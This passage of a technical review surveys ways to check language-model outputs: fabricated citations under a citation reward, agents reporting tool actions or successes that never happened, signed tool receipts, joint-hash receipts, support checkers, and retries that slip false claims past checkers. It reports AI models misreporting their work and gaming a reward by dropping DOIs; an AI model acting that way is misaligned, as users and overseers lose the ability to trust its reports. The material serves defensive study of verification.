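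Part of the gain may also come from the model including fewer DOIs. Before training, 54% of the references had a DOI, and afterwards only 14% did. The checker rejects a reference if its DOI belongs to a different paper, even when the title is real, so the model could get more references accepted by leaving out invented DOIs, without recalling any more real papers. In one example that Goyal prints, four of the six references rejected before training failed because of a mismatched DOI. Leaving out DOIs also removes the identifier that a reader or a program would look up first.

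Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer with a share v of its references accepted gets a reward of 3v − 2, which is more than the −1 for citing nothing only if v is above one third. The checker accepted only 23% of the model's references even after training, and the average reward was −1.31. The model would have received a higher reward by never citing anything, but it kept giving more than seven references per answer. Each update compared only four answers to the same question, so the model couldn't learn that leaving out references raises the reward unless at least one of the four did so.

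The trained model also cited well-known sources more often, mentioning the *New England Journal of Medicine* 89 times, up from 68. This led it to landmark studies on common conditions, but it did worse on niche subjects. When asked how cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis, affects liver enzymes, it cited famous papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The average reward fell more on this question than on any other, even though the checker would have accepted any real paper, however irrelevant. Rewarding relevance as well would require a program that can judge what each paper says about the question.

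## Tying reports of actions to execution records

Anyone can look up a reference in a public database years after a model wrote it, but a test run may leave no trace except what the surrounding software saved at the time. If the software saved nothing, the user has only the model's claim that the run took place.

### How often models report actions that never happened

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models tasks that required simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. A program counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a result or action that only a tool could have supplied, but no tool had returned anything. The four open models, all small, had rates of 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, 17.0% for Qwen2.5 14B, 6.5% for Qwen2.5 3B and zero for Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 runs each. The commercial models varied almost as much, from 38.5% for Gemini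 2.0 Flash to zero for GPT-4o, which had only 50 runs. These rates are undercounts, because the program missed about three in ten of the cases that a judge model flagged.

The software that ran the models caused most of these fabrications. Each model wrote its tool call as text, but nothing made it stop and wait for the result. If it went on to write a final answer, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model answered without a tool result.

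The rates therefore apply only to this setup. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of its runs here but in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. Developers can prevent this kind of fabrication by halting the model as soon as it completes a call and rejecting any output that contains both a call and a final answer.

People don't reliably notice such answers. Three annotators judged 100 of the runs by comparing each answer with a description of the task. In eight cases, the majority accepted a plausible result even though no tool had run.

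Filters that look for the typical form of a fake tool call can miss unsupported answers that don't take that form. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for a metal 3D-printing process. In baseline runs where the model called no tool, 80.4% of its answers contained an invented call written out as text, and 17.5% also contained an invented result, such as a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. A filter for tool-call markup and model-style values blocked every answer with such markup. With a neutral prompt, the markup disappeared and the filter blocked only 12% of answers, but the model still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings in 90% of its answers to 505 requests for them.

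### What models report after a tool fails

A tool can also run and fail. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a user's request and the record of a tool call that had already failed, such as a crashed test run. They counted a false success if the response claimed that the unavailable action or check had succeeded. Each model answered 100 tasks twice under three sets of instructions. The first was an ordinary prompt. The second told the model to disclose the failure and claim nothing it hadn't observed. The third required four fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the percentage of false successes:

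| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to disclose | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The first column overstates the risk in ordinary use because most of the tasks put the model under pressure. For Nemotron, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice and near zero when the prompt was neutral. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks, so they account for 17 percentage points of these three models' 28.5% average.

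The four fields worked well even for the two 8-billion-parameter models, whereas the unknown label in *PhantomFill* hardly helped small models. One likely reason is that the failure was already visible in the text here, and the status field made the model state whether the action had failed before it wrote anything else. But the instructions changed the wording, rules and layout together, so the test doesn't show which of these changes helped.

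Tools can fail without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if the model gave a value anyway or made up a reason for refusing, such as a privacy policy. When they prompted the model to rely on the tool's value, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest, and nearly all of those gave a value.

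The rate of dishonest responses depended mostly on the tool's reported status. When the tool returned "error", none of the responses was dishonest. When it returned "ok" with an unusable value, the rate was 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]", 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% for empty results. Repeating the unusable text as the answer also counts as fabrication, but some of these responses would mislead nobody. A user who reads that an account balance is "#Zx!!" will know that something went wrong. Sethi and colleagues also tested three other models and found higher rates in the smaller ones.

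Their remedy is an added instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer. It reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. The test by Zhu and colleagues has the same gap, as they acknowledge. Before adopting either format, a developer should also run it on successful calls and count how often the model withholds a good result.

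A status that the model writes is still its own report, and a second model that reads the transcript is a poor check on it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks. In the domains where only the agent could act, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of the runs it had failed. In telecom, where the customer also acts, the share was 3%. Advani then tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges gave too much weight to confident closing remarks. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Comparing the claim with the database that the agent was supposed to change would show whether it had succeeded, without any need to judge tone.

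### A signed receipt for every tool call

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that makes such comparisons routine. NabaOS runs every tool itself and signs a record of what happened, and the model must cite the record behind each of its claims.

The signature is a keyed hash. An ordinary hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Anyone can calculate an ordinary hash, including someone who has altered the text. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key. Only software that holds the key can produce the right code. The model never receives the key, so it can't make a valid receipt for a call that didn't take place.

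Suppose a user asks an assistant to check for messages from Alice, and it answers "You have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The answer goes through these steps:

1. The model requests an email search. The software runs it and finds three messages.
2. The software creates a receipt with a number, the tool's name, hashes of the request and of the full output, the result count of 3, a few extracted facts (sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update"), the time and the duration. It signs the receipt and stores it.
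3. The software gives the model the search results and the receipt number, but not the whole receipt, with an instruction to label each claim.
4. The model writes its answer. It then adds a tag for the claim, with the label for direct tool output and the receipt number.
5. A verifier looks up the receipt, recalculates the signature and compares the 3 in the answer with the stored count. It also compares the sender and other stated details with the stored facts.
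6. The user receives the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

If the model had written "5 emails", the comparison in step 5 would have failed. If it had made up the search and the receipt number, the lookup would have found nothing.

Basu takes the six evidence labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge, and its later extensions. As in Sauron, the label determines the check:

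| Evidence label | Example | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The signature, count and facts in the receipt |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | That the receipt contains the premises, here emails from Alice |
| Comparison | A likeness between two results | That the comparison is valid |
| External source | "Interest rates are expected to rise according to Reuters" | That a tool fetched the source |
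| Absence | "No emails were found" | That the result count is zero |
| Ungrounded | An opinion with no tool result behind it | Nothing, and the user gets a warning |

Only the checks on direct tool output and absence come close to confirming a claim. The inference check would pass "Alice seems delighted about the deadline" as easily as "Alice seems worried about the deadline", because it requires only an email from Alice. The absence check passes a claim even if the model misspelled her name in the search. Basu's step-by-step protocol gives no procedure for comparisons.

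The verifier also can't confirm the original answer's claim that all three emails are about the deadline, because the sample receipt lists only one subject. Confirming it would require the software to store all three subjects and the verifier to decide whether each one concerns the deadline.

### What the signature covers

The text of Basu's paper says that changing the result count would invalidate the signature. According to the printed formula, it wouldn't:

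signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, key)

Each receipt is signed with HMAC-SHA256, a standard keyed hash. The signature does not cover the result count, the extracted facts or the duration, so someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature.

This doesn't help a model that miscounts, since the model can't edit the receipts, but it matters if a bug or an intruder can. The simplest fix is to sign every field. If the software also keeps the tool's full output, it can check that output against the signed hash and recount the emails.

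With a keyed hash, the verifier needs the same key as the signer, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. That is acceptable when one company runs both the signer and the verifier. An outside auditor would need a public-key signature, which uses one key for signing and another for checking.

### Results of the receipt test

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were free of errors and 1,200 contained one of six types of error, with 200 scenarios for each type:

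| Injected error | Detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2 |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3 |
| Wrong fact, such as a different sender | 89.1 |
| Wrong count | 87.6 |
| Inference presented as direct tool output | 82.3 |
| Web source that the agent never fetched | 78.4 |

The checks added about 12 milliseconds per response and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. If one response in twenty contains an error, a little over half of the warnings would be right.

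Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types are equally common and their rates average 87.2%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of detections out of 200, so Basu must have counted or averaged in some other way. The system also missed 5.8% of the fabricated tool calls, which is puzzling because looking up a nonexistent receipt number should always fail.

The more serious limitation is that Basu injected the errors by editing correct responses. Basu fabricated tool calls by adding references to call numbers that didn't exist, which a lookup can catch. The coding assistant that says "I ran the tests and all passed" gives no call number. Software could search the receipts for a test run and find none, but it would first have to recognise that the assistant is claiming to have run the tests. Basu agrees that real errors may be subtler than the injected ones.

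Like Proof-Carrying Numbers, the method depends on the model to supply the tags. About 92% of responses from Claude included them, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models, whose sizes Basu doesn't give. As a precaution, the system treats a response without tags as entirely ungrounded, but 71% of the claims rated ungrounded were correct, so users would see warnings on many good answers. A model can also attach the wrong label. If it marks an inference as direct tool output, the verifier has to rely on a rough comparison with the stored facts.

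Untagged answers are harder to check than they seem. Gurram tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. The rule withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a run without the rule, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, though the scoring was crude. One reason for the poor result was that the rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for claims.

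A developer can avoid most fabricated reports of actions by having software write the report. After the assistant finishes, the software can list the actions taken, for example "Files edited: 1. Test runs: 0". The user then sees that no tests ran, even if the model writes that they did. This is the same idea as having software insert a number or export a reference.

### A genuine receipt attached to the wrong claim

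A valid signature proves that a receipt is genuine, but not that it belongs to the claim next to it. Suppose a company keeps its assistant's answers for auditors, with the citations in one file and the tool call logs in another. One answer gives Nordic revenue as €18.2 million, and another gives it as €16.9 million for a different quarter. Someone then attaches the first answer's citation and log to the second answer. An auditor who checks each record separately will find nothing wrong, because neither record has been altered, the citation leads to a real page, and the log describes a real run.

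Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by tying the parts together with one hash:

1. The software records every event of the run in order, up to and including the answer, and hashes the whole sequence.
2. It records where the claim appears in that sequence, using the event's number, the field and the first and last character positions. It also hashes the claim itself.
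3. It lists the evidence, with the document, the character range, a hash of the passage and the exact quote.
4. It records which version of the source the agent saw and whether the agent had permission to read it.
5. It joins the results of these steps and hashes them again:

D = SHA-256(run ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ version)

The sign ‖ joins the items in order, and each item is the hash or record from the steps above. The full formula also begins with a fixed label for the record type. To check a receipt, a verifier cuts the text out of the saved answer at the recorded position, compares it with the claim, rereads the source passage and recalculates the hash. If someone reuses a receipt for another claim, run or source version, at least one of these checks should fail.

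A web page that supported a claim on Monday may no longer support it by Friday. Without a record of which version was cited, an auditor can't tell whether the citation is outdated or was false from the start.

Hu and colleagues started with valid receipts and made 1,280 substitutions of ten kinds, such as replacing the claim or swapping in the log from another run. Their verifier detected 1,275 of them (99.6%). They also compared it with simpler ways of keeping records. The table gives the percentage detected for four kinds of substitution:

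| Records kept | Claim | Evidence | Run | Source version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9 | 71.1 | 2.3 | 64.1 |
| Log only | 3.1 | 1.6 | 57.8 | 8.6 |
| Both, kept separately | 18.0 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| Both, with a shared run number | 22.7 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 71.1 |
| Joint hash | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

Checking for a shared run number catches most receipts from other runs but few swapped claims, because the number doesn't identify the sentence that the evidence belongs to. Recording the claim's position identifies that sentence. When Hu and colleagues removed only the position check, detection of swapped claims fell from 99.2% to 3.1%, and detection of other substitutions didn't change.

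A hash comparison should detect any change to the data it covers, so the high rates mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They don't measure how often receipts get attached to the wrong claims in practice. The five misses are harder to explain than the 1,275 detections, because an exact comparison should have caught all five. Each miss involved a different kind of substitution.

Each receipt takes up 1,876 bytes, and creating and checking it takes less than a millisecond. The software can also rerun the agent and compare the two event sequences, but this takes about 17 seconds and works only if the tools return the same results again.

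The joint hash has no secret key, so an intruder who can replace both the records and the stored hash can calculate a new hash that matches the new records. Hu and colleagues leave protection against this to outside means, such as a signed log that nobody can rewrite. The simplest solution is probably to sign the joint hash with a key, as NabaOS does with its receipts.

### Trusting the recorder and the tool

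Both schemes work only if the recorder, the program that logs events, does so accurately. If it logs a test run that didn't happen, every later check will confirm that run. This is a practical concern with coding assistants, which can often run commands and read files on the computer that stores the receipts and the key. The recorder should run under a separate account or on another machine, so that the assistant can't write to the log or read the key.

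Checking claims against receipts also relies on the tool's output being correct. Basu reports that 98.7% of "Fully Verified" claims were correct and attributes most of the remaining errors to tools that returned wrong data. The silent failures that Sethi and colleagues studied would also get valid receipts with the status "ok". Sethi and colleagues suggest having software convert such failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. They haven't tested this, but it is promising because their model fabricated nothing when it received explicit errors. For example, a few lines of code could reject any account balance that isn't a number.

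A tool call can also run correctly on the wrong inputs. In another experiment, Gurram intercepted the first tool call of a run and changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester. When the changed call ran without an error message, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%, and it was rare for a model to notice the mismatch and repeat the call. The receipt for Manchester's weather would still be valid, so a verifier has to compare the tool's inputs with the user's request to catch this error. The receipt should therefore store the inputs in readable form as well as their hash.

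The joint hash prevents anyone from rearranging events later, but a report could still rely on a test run from before the last edit. To catch this, the test receipt could include a hash of the tested code. A verifier can compare that with a hash of the finished code and reject the report if they differ.

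## Checking support and handling failed checks

Suppose a model reads the invented quarterly report and writes "Revenue in the Nordic countries fell to €18.2 million". It cites page 7 and quotes "Revenue in the Nordic countries was €18.2 million". The page exists, the quotation is exact and the figure is right, so the answer passes the source check. But the quotation doesn't support the claim that revenue fell, and the next sentence of the report shows that it rose from €16.9 million in the same quarter of last year.

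A support check compares what the claim means with what the evidence means. Software can approximate this by comparing words and numbers, a model can attempt the comparison directly, or a person can read both texts.

### Comparing words, numbers and meanings

The cheapest check counts shared words. Hu and colleagues, who designed the joint hash for receipts, also tested ways of checking support. Their overlap rule splits both texts into words and ignores capitals, repetitions and anything one character long. It accepts the claim if

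|C ∩ E| / |C| ≥ 0.5

where C is the set of words in the claim and E the set of words in the evidence. The false claim about Nordic revenue has nine such words, and seven of them are in the quotation, so the rule accepts it. The two missing words are "fell" and "to". The rule also splits "18.2" into "18" and "2" and then discards the 2, so it would accept "€18.9 million" just as easily.

Hu and colleagues therefore added rules for details that can make a claim false even when most of its words match the evidence. Every number, name, date and other time expression in the claim must occur in the evidence. The software also rejects the claim if it contains one word of a pair of opposites, such as "reliable" and "unreliable", and the evidence contains the other.

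The number rule would catch "€18.9 million", but the false claim about the fall would probably still pass. The paper's list of 23 opposite pairs doesn't include "rose" and "fell", and adding that pair wouldn't help, because the verb in the quotation is "was". It is safer to treat a rise or fall as a computed claim, for which the model supplies both figures and software compares them.

An entailment model is a language model, often a small one, trained on labelled pairs of texts to classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given a source and a claim, it assigns a probability to each label, and software accepts the claim if the probability of "implies" is high enough. The model can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the source.

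A general language model can also be given the claim and the evidence and prompted to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. A person can make the same judgment and also read the rest of the page, but this takes longer, and people don't always agree either.

### How well the checks work

On 20 sample cases, the overlap rule accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims, and the version with the extra rules accepted none. Both accepted 8 of the 9 supported claims. But Hu and colleagues had calibrated the rules on these cases, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on new ones.

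They then collected 384 other pairs of claims and passages. Two annotators labelled each pair without seeing what any checker had decided, and a third person settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published rates imply that half of the claims were supported:

| Check | Unsupported claims accepted (%) | Supported claims accepted (%) | Time per pair |
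|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 93.8 | 99.0 | 0.04 ms |
| Word overlap | 32.3 | 88.5 | 0.06 ms |
| Entailment model | 14.6 | 87.0 | 6.84 ms |
| Model as judge | 12.0 | 88.5 | 0.73 s |
| Overlap with extra rules | 7.3 | 85.4 | 0.23 ms |

The first row shows that a valid receipt is almost no evidence of support. The rules did best at rejecting unsupported claims, accepting 14 where the judge accepted 23, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The judge accepted six more of the supported claims than the rules did. The rules' main advantage is that they run about 3,000 times faster and use no tokens.

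Of the 62 unsupported claims that passed the overlap rule, the number rule stopped 15, the name rule another 15, the time rule 10 and the opposite pairs 8. Together they wrongly rejected only six supported claims. Making the overlap rule stricter was far worse. When it required every word of the claim to appear in the evidence, it still accepted 5.2% of the unsupported claims, but the share of supported claims it accepted fell to 58.3%.

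The test may also favor the rules because it includes the kinds of error they target. Hu and colleagues also tested wordings that weren't in the calibration, such as unfamiliar names for a company, unit conversions and negated paraphrases. On this test, the rules accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims and the judge accepted 12.5%, and their F1 scores were almost identical. Rules will probably need maintenance as new wordings turn up.

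In a test on complete tasks, adding the rules to an agent that already used word overlap cut the share of unsupported claims it accepted from 12.0% to 6.2%. The share of tasks it completed hardly changed (73.1% before and 72.8% after). All of these results come from the people who designed the rules, so a developer should repeat the comparison on a labelled sample of their own claims. The sample should include near misses, such as last year's figure or the right figure for a neighbouring region, because even a weak checker can reject obviously irrelevant quotations.

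### Quotations that don't establish the answer

Unsupported citations are common even when the model chooses from passages that exist. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) reports a review of 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, an older small model. The model received three passages per question and was told to cite them. Only 44.4% of the answers cited evidence that supported them. Another 24.8% had partial support, 12.0% cited irrelevant evidence and 10.7% cited evidence that contradicted the answer. The rest were incomplete or unclear.

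In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) tested four newer models on 128 questions about each of 16 invented firms. Each model read a firm's entire public record and had to support its answers with exact quotations, or write "UNDETERMINED" if the evidence was insufficient. Al Ameen counted an answer as quote-backed if every quotation appeared word for word in the cited record. Excluding answers the scoring program couldn't resolve, only 49% to 73% of quote-backed answers were correct.

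A blind audit then examined the correct quote-backed answers to see whether the quotation established the answer. Finally, Al Ameen added 64 articles and interviews that plainly stated some of the facts, and repeated the test. The table gives the results in percent:

| Model | Correct, original record | Quotation establishes a correct answer, original record | Correct, articles added | Quotation establishes a correct answer, articles added |
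|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 65 | 79 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 3 | 62 | 48 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 50 | 27 | 66 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49 | 30 | 64 | 74 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the quotation established the answer in only 3 of 98 correct cases. Many questions were about events such as a pending acquisition, for which the right answer is usually "no". A model can guess "no" and attach any sentence on a related topic. In one case, a sentence about last year's accounts was quoted as evidence that no funding round was being prepared. An evaluator who checked only the answer and the wording of the quotation would have counted such cases as successes.

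The low scores on the original record partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The answer key contained private facts that the record often didn't state, and for 56 of the 128 questions no system found the right answer for any firm. The test is therefore a poor measure of how often models misread a clear statement, but it does show how readily they attach a quotation to a guess. The test with the articles is closer to ordinary document work, and even there, for more than half of the correct answers that Llama gave with a quotation, the quotation didn't establish the answer.

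Al Ameen, a lone researcher, compares the models with his own system, which derives each answer from recorded evidence by fixed rules. Its certified answers were right in 42 of 45 resolved cases, but it produced them for under 3% of the questions, and the questions were about firms he had used during development. In one error, the system gave a firm with 450 employees a headcount of 400, based on the sentence "Revised salary letters are going out to around 400 of the team". It had extracted the number correctly and could reproduce each step, but the sentence wasn't about the size of the whole firm.

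He also proposes a test that he hasn't yet run. The developer asks each question again, supplying only the cited quotation, and counts how many answers no longer follow from it. A model might still answer from memory, so the test works best with invented or private documents.

### Whether models use the evidence they cite

A model can also give the right answer and cite the wrong part of the document. *CiteVQA* (2026) measures this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. The model must answer each question and identify the paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence, and it gets credit only if both are right. The best of the 20 models tested scored 76.0 out of 100.

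The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but only 59 when the location also had to be right. The strongest open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5, and most of the smaller ones scored below 10. Many models didn't find the right page. When the researchers narrowed the search to the relevant document or pages, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose by more than 13 points, so a developer with a small model should have software narrow the search first.

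The use of models to build the benchmark may also have affected the ranking. The researchers used Gemini 3.0 Flash, among others, to trace the chain of evidence for each question, and another Gemini model scored highest. When several passages would support an answer, a related model might choose the same one. This is unlikely to explain the open models' low scores, since choosing a different suitable passage would not account for most of the gap between 76 and 10.

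Citing the correct location doesn't prove that the model used the evidence there. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence that three open models cited with the evidence that influenced their answers. For each passage, image, or second of audio or video, OmniTrace adds up the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next token.

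To test whether a part mattered, the researchers kept the model's answer fixed and replaced that part of the input with a blank of the same length. They then measured how much less probable the answer became, compared with blanking the same number of random parts. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the parts chosen by OmniTrace had 3.1 times the effect of the cited parts in audio and 1.7 times the effect in documents. In video, the two effects were about equal.

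When instructed to cite, the model named a valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, but only 38% about audio and 31% about video. Of the 120 audio answers that included a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also reduced the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so developers should measure accuracy again after adding a citation instruction.

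These results don't hold for every model. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the video seconds and document passages the model cited mattered more than the ones OmniTrace chose. Yan and colleagues also evaluated their own method, which needs access to the model's weights and so can't run on most commercial services.

A model may produce an answer from its training and then find a passage that supports it. This may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but it matters when documents change, because the model may keep giving the old figure. A developer can test any model for this by changing 18.2 to 18.7 in a copy of the report and checking whether the answer changes too.

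### Wrong answers with a list of evidence

Requiring less precise evidence, such as a list of files, provides even less protection. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Every answer had to include a confidence score and a list of evidence files. In the clean version, the models received only the files that contained the answer, and in the buried version they had to find those files among irrelevant ones. Each model answered every question three times in both versions. The table gives percentages of all scored answers:

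| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, buried | Freely given but wrong, clean | Freely given but wrong, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9 | 78.9 | 17.1 | 9.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0 | 74.0 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 67.5 | 14.8 | 32.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 17.1 | 25.2 |

An answer is "freely given" if the model gives it before using up its search budget. When the evidence was buried, freely given wrong answers became more common for four models and less common for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Those two ran out of budget in 20% and 55% of the buried runs, respectively, and then had to answer with whatever they had found. Accuracy across all answers fell for all six models.

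The models had the most trouble with long chains of evidence. With buried files, they correctly answered at least 92% of questions involving two linked look-ups, but between 38% and 71% of those involving five. Sánchez assigned the number of look-ups when designing the questions and hasn't shown that every step is necessary.

The grading program makes the exact figures uncertain. It accepted a text answer only if it contained the expected text or a listed variant, so it could reject "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A review also found two questions that were faulty when checked against their source documents. Without them, the drop in accuracy is statistically clear only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sánchez works for Toryx Inc. and is developing this kind of audit further, but he describes these problems in detail and declines to rank the models.

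The review of the grader also showed that an automated judge can be too lenient. An automated second grading had overturned many of the program's rejections. Sánchez checked 34 of these reversals by hand and disagreed with four. A developer who uses a model as a judge should therefore check a sample of the claims it accepts as well as the ones it rejects.

The models' confidence scores were poor at flagging wrong answers. Under the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers with a numeric score had a confidence of 80 or more. A fairer grading would lower that share to about half, which is still too high for a system that sends only low-confidence answers to a person. Sánchez scored the answers rather than the lists of files, so we can't tell from the test whether a model missed the right file or misread it.

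### What to do after a failed check

Software can respond to a failed check by retrying with the reason, correcting the answer, withholding it or sending it to a person. The right response depends on what failed:

| Problem | First response |
|---|---|
| The database or web page didn't respond | Repeat the check, not the answer |
| The scale conflicts with a clear "in thousands" heading | Let software correct the scale |
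| The quotation isn't on the cited page | Allow one retry |
| The quotation is genuine but doesn't support the claim | Withhold the claim or send it to a person |
| Two reliable sources disagree | Send both to a person |
| The assistant reports a test run without a receipt | Run the tests |

Corrections are safest when software can derive the right value, as it can for a growth rate with two verified inputs. For other errors, a developer could plant mistakes, such as a wrong year or a reversed direction, in correct financial answers and train a small model to find and undo them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and the model can introduce new mistakes, so every edited answer has to go through all the checks again.

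When the software withholds a value, it should record why, so that nobody mistakes a failed support check for "not found". It must also withhold anything it calculated from the rejected value. If the €16.9 million fails the check, the software must also withhold the 7.7% growth rate, but it can keep the €18.2 million.

A reviewer needs the claim, the complete passage around the quotation and the reason the check failed. It is better to withhold the model's confidence and explanation at first, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can sway people. Human review is worth paying for mainly where an error would be expensive, as in a loan decision, or where software can't settle the question.

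### How retries can defeat the checker

A retry works well for a slip, such as a quotation with a missing word. But the error message also reveals what an acceptable answer looks like. Given the message "the quoted line must contain 61.4", the model can search for any line with 61.4 and find the group's marketing spending. Nandula gives this explanation for the wrong answers that retries let through in the test on company filings.

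Repeated attempts also give a false claim more chances to slip through. If a checker accepts an unsupported claim with probability f, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

At the 7.3% rate that Hu and colleagues measured for their rules, five independent attempts would have about a 32% chance of getting past the checker at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that learns why each one failed may succeed more often than this. The same problem arises within one answer if a claim needs only one supporting quotation, as in their system, because a model that attaches five quotations gets five chances.

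The safest way to retry is to give the model the question and the source again, without the rejected value. The prompt can include the fact that the evidence didn't support the claim and a reminder that "not found" is an acceptable answer, but it shouldn't describe text that would pass the check. One retry is usually enough. The software should keep the first attempt and mark the second as a retry, so that the developer can measure how often accepted retries are wrong.

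A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so it adapts only to the messages in that conversation. If a developer later trains the model on the answers that passed, the adaptation becomes permanent. Training then favours whatever the checker accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake, much as Goyal's citation reward led a model to favour famous papers over relevant ones. To prevent this, people should label some of the training examples, and the final evaluation should use a checker that wasn't used in training.

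### The errors that remain

To see what the checks can achieve, suppose a system has to fill in 1,000 fields, 800 of which have an answer in the documents. The model gets 720 of these right and misreads 80. It invents values for 180 of the 200 unanswerable fields and correctly writes "not found" for the other 20. It thus returns 980 values, of which 260 (26.5%) are wrong.

Suppose also that the checks reject 95% of the inventions, 40% of the misreadings and 2% of the right values:

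| Type of value | Before the checks | Rejected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 14.4 | 705.6 |
| Misread | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| Invented | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Total | 980 | 217.4 | 762.6 |

The share of wrong values falls to 57 out of 762.6, or 7.5%. The system still returns a value for 94% of the answerable fields. But 48 of the 57 remaining errors are misreadings, which are harder to catch because they come from real text.

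Catching more inventions would therefore reduce errors only slightly. If the checks caught every invention, the error rate would fall from 7.5% to 6.4%, whereas catching 80% of the misreadings instead of 40% would lower it to 3.4%. For company accounts, that would mean checking units, column headings and dates before buying a better detector of invented figures.

Retries could raise the error rate. If 50 of the rejected fields passed on a second attempt and 28% of those values were wrong, as in Nandula's test, the rate would rise from 7.5% to 8.7%, though the system would also return 36 more correct values.

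Sending all 217 rejected fields to a person wouldn't help much either. Even if the reviewer resolved them all perfectly, the error rate would fall only to 7.0%, because the 57 errors are among the values that passed. The review would mainly recover answers the system had withheld. To find the errors, the reviewer has to check accepted values, starting with the kinds the model most often misreads.
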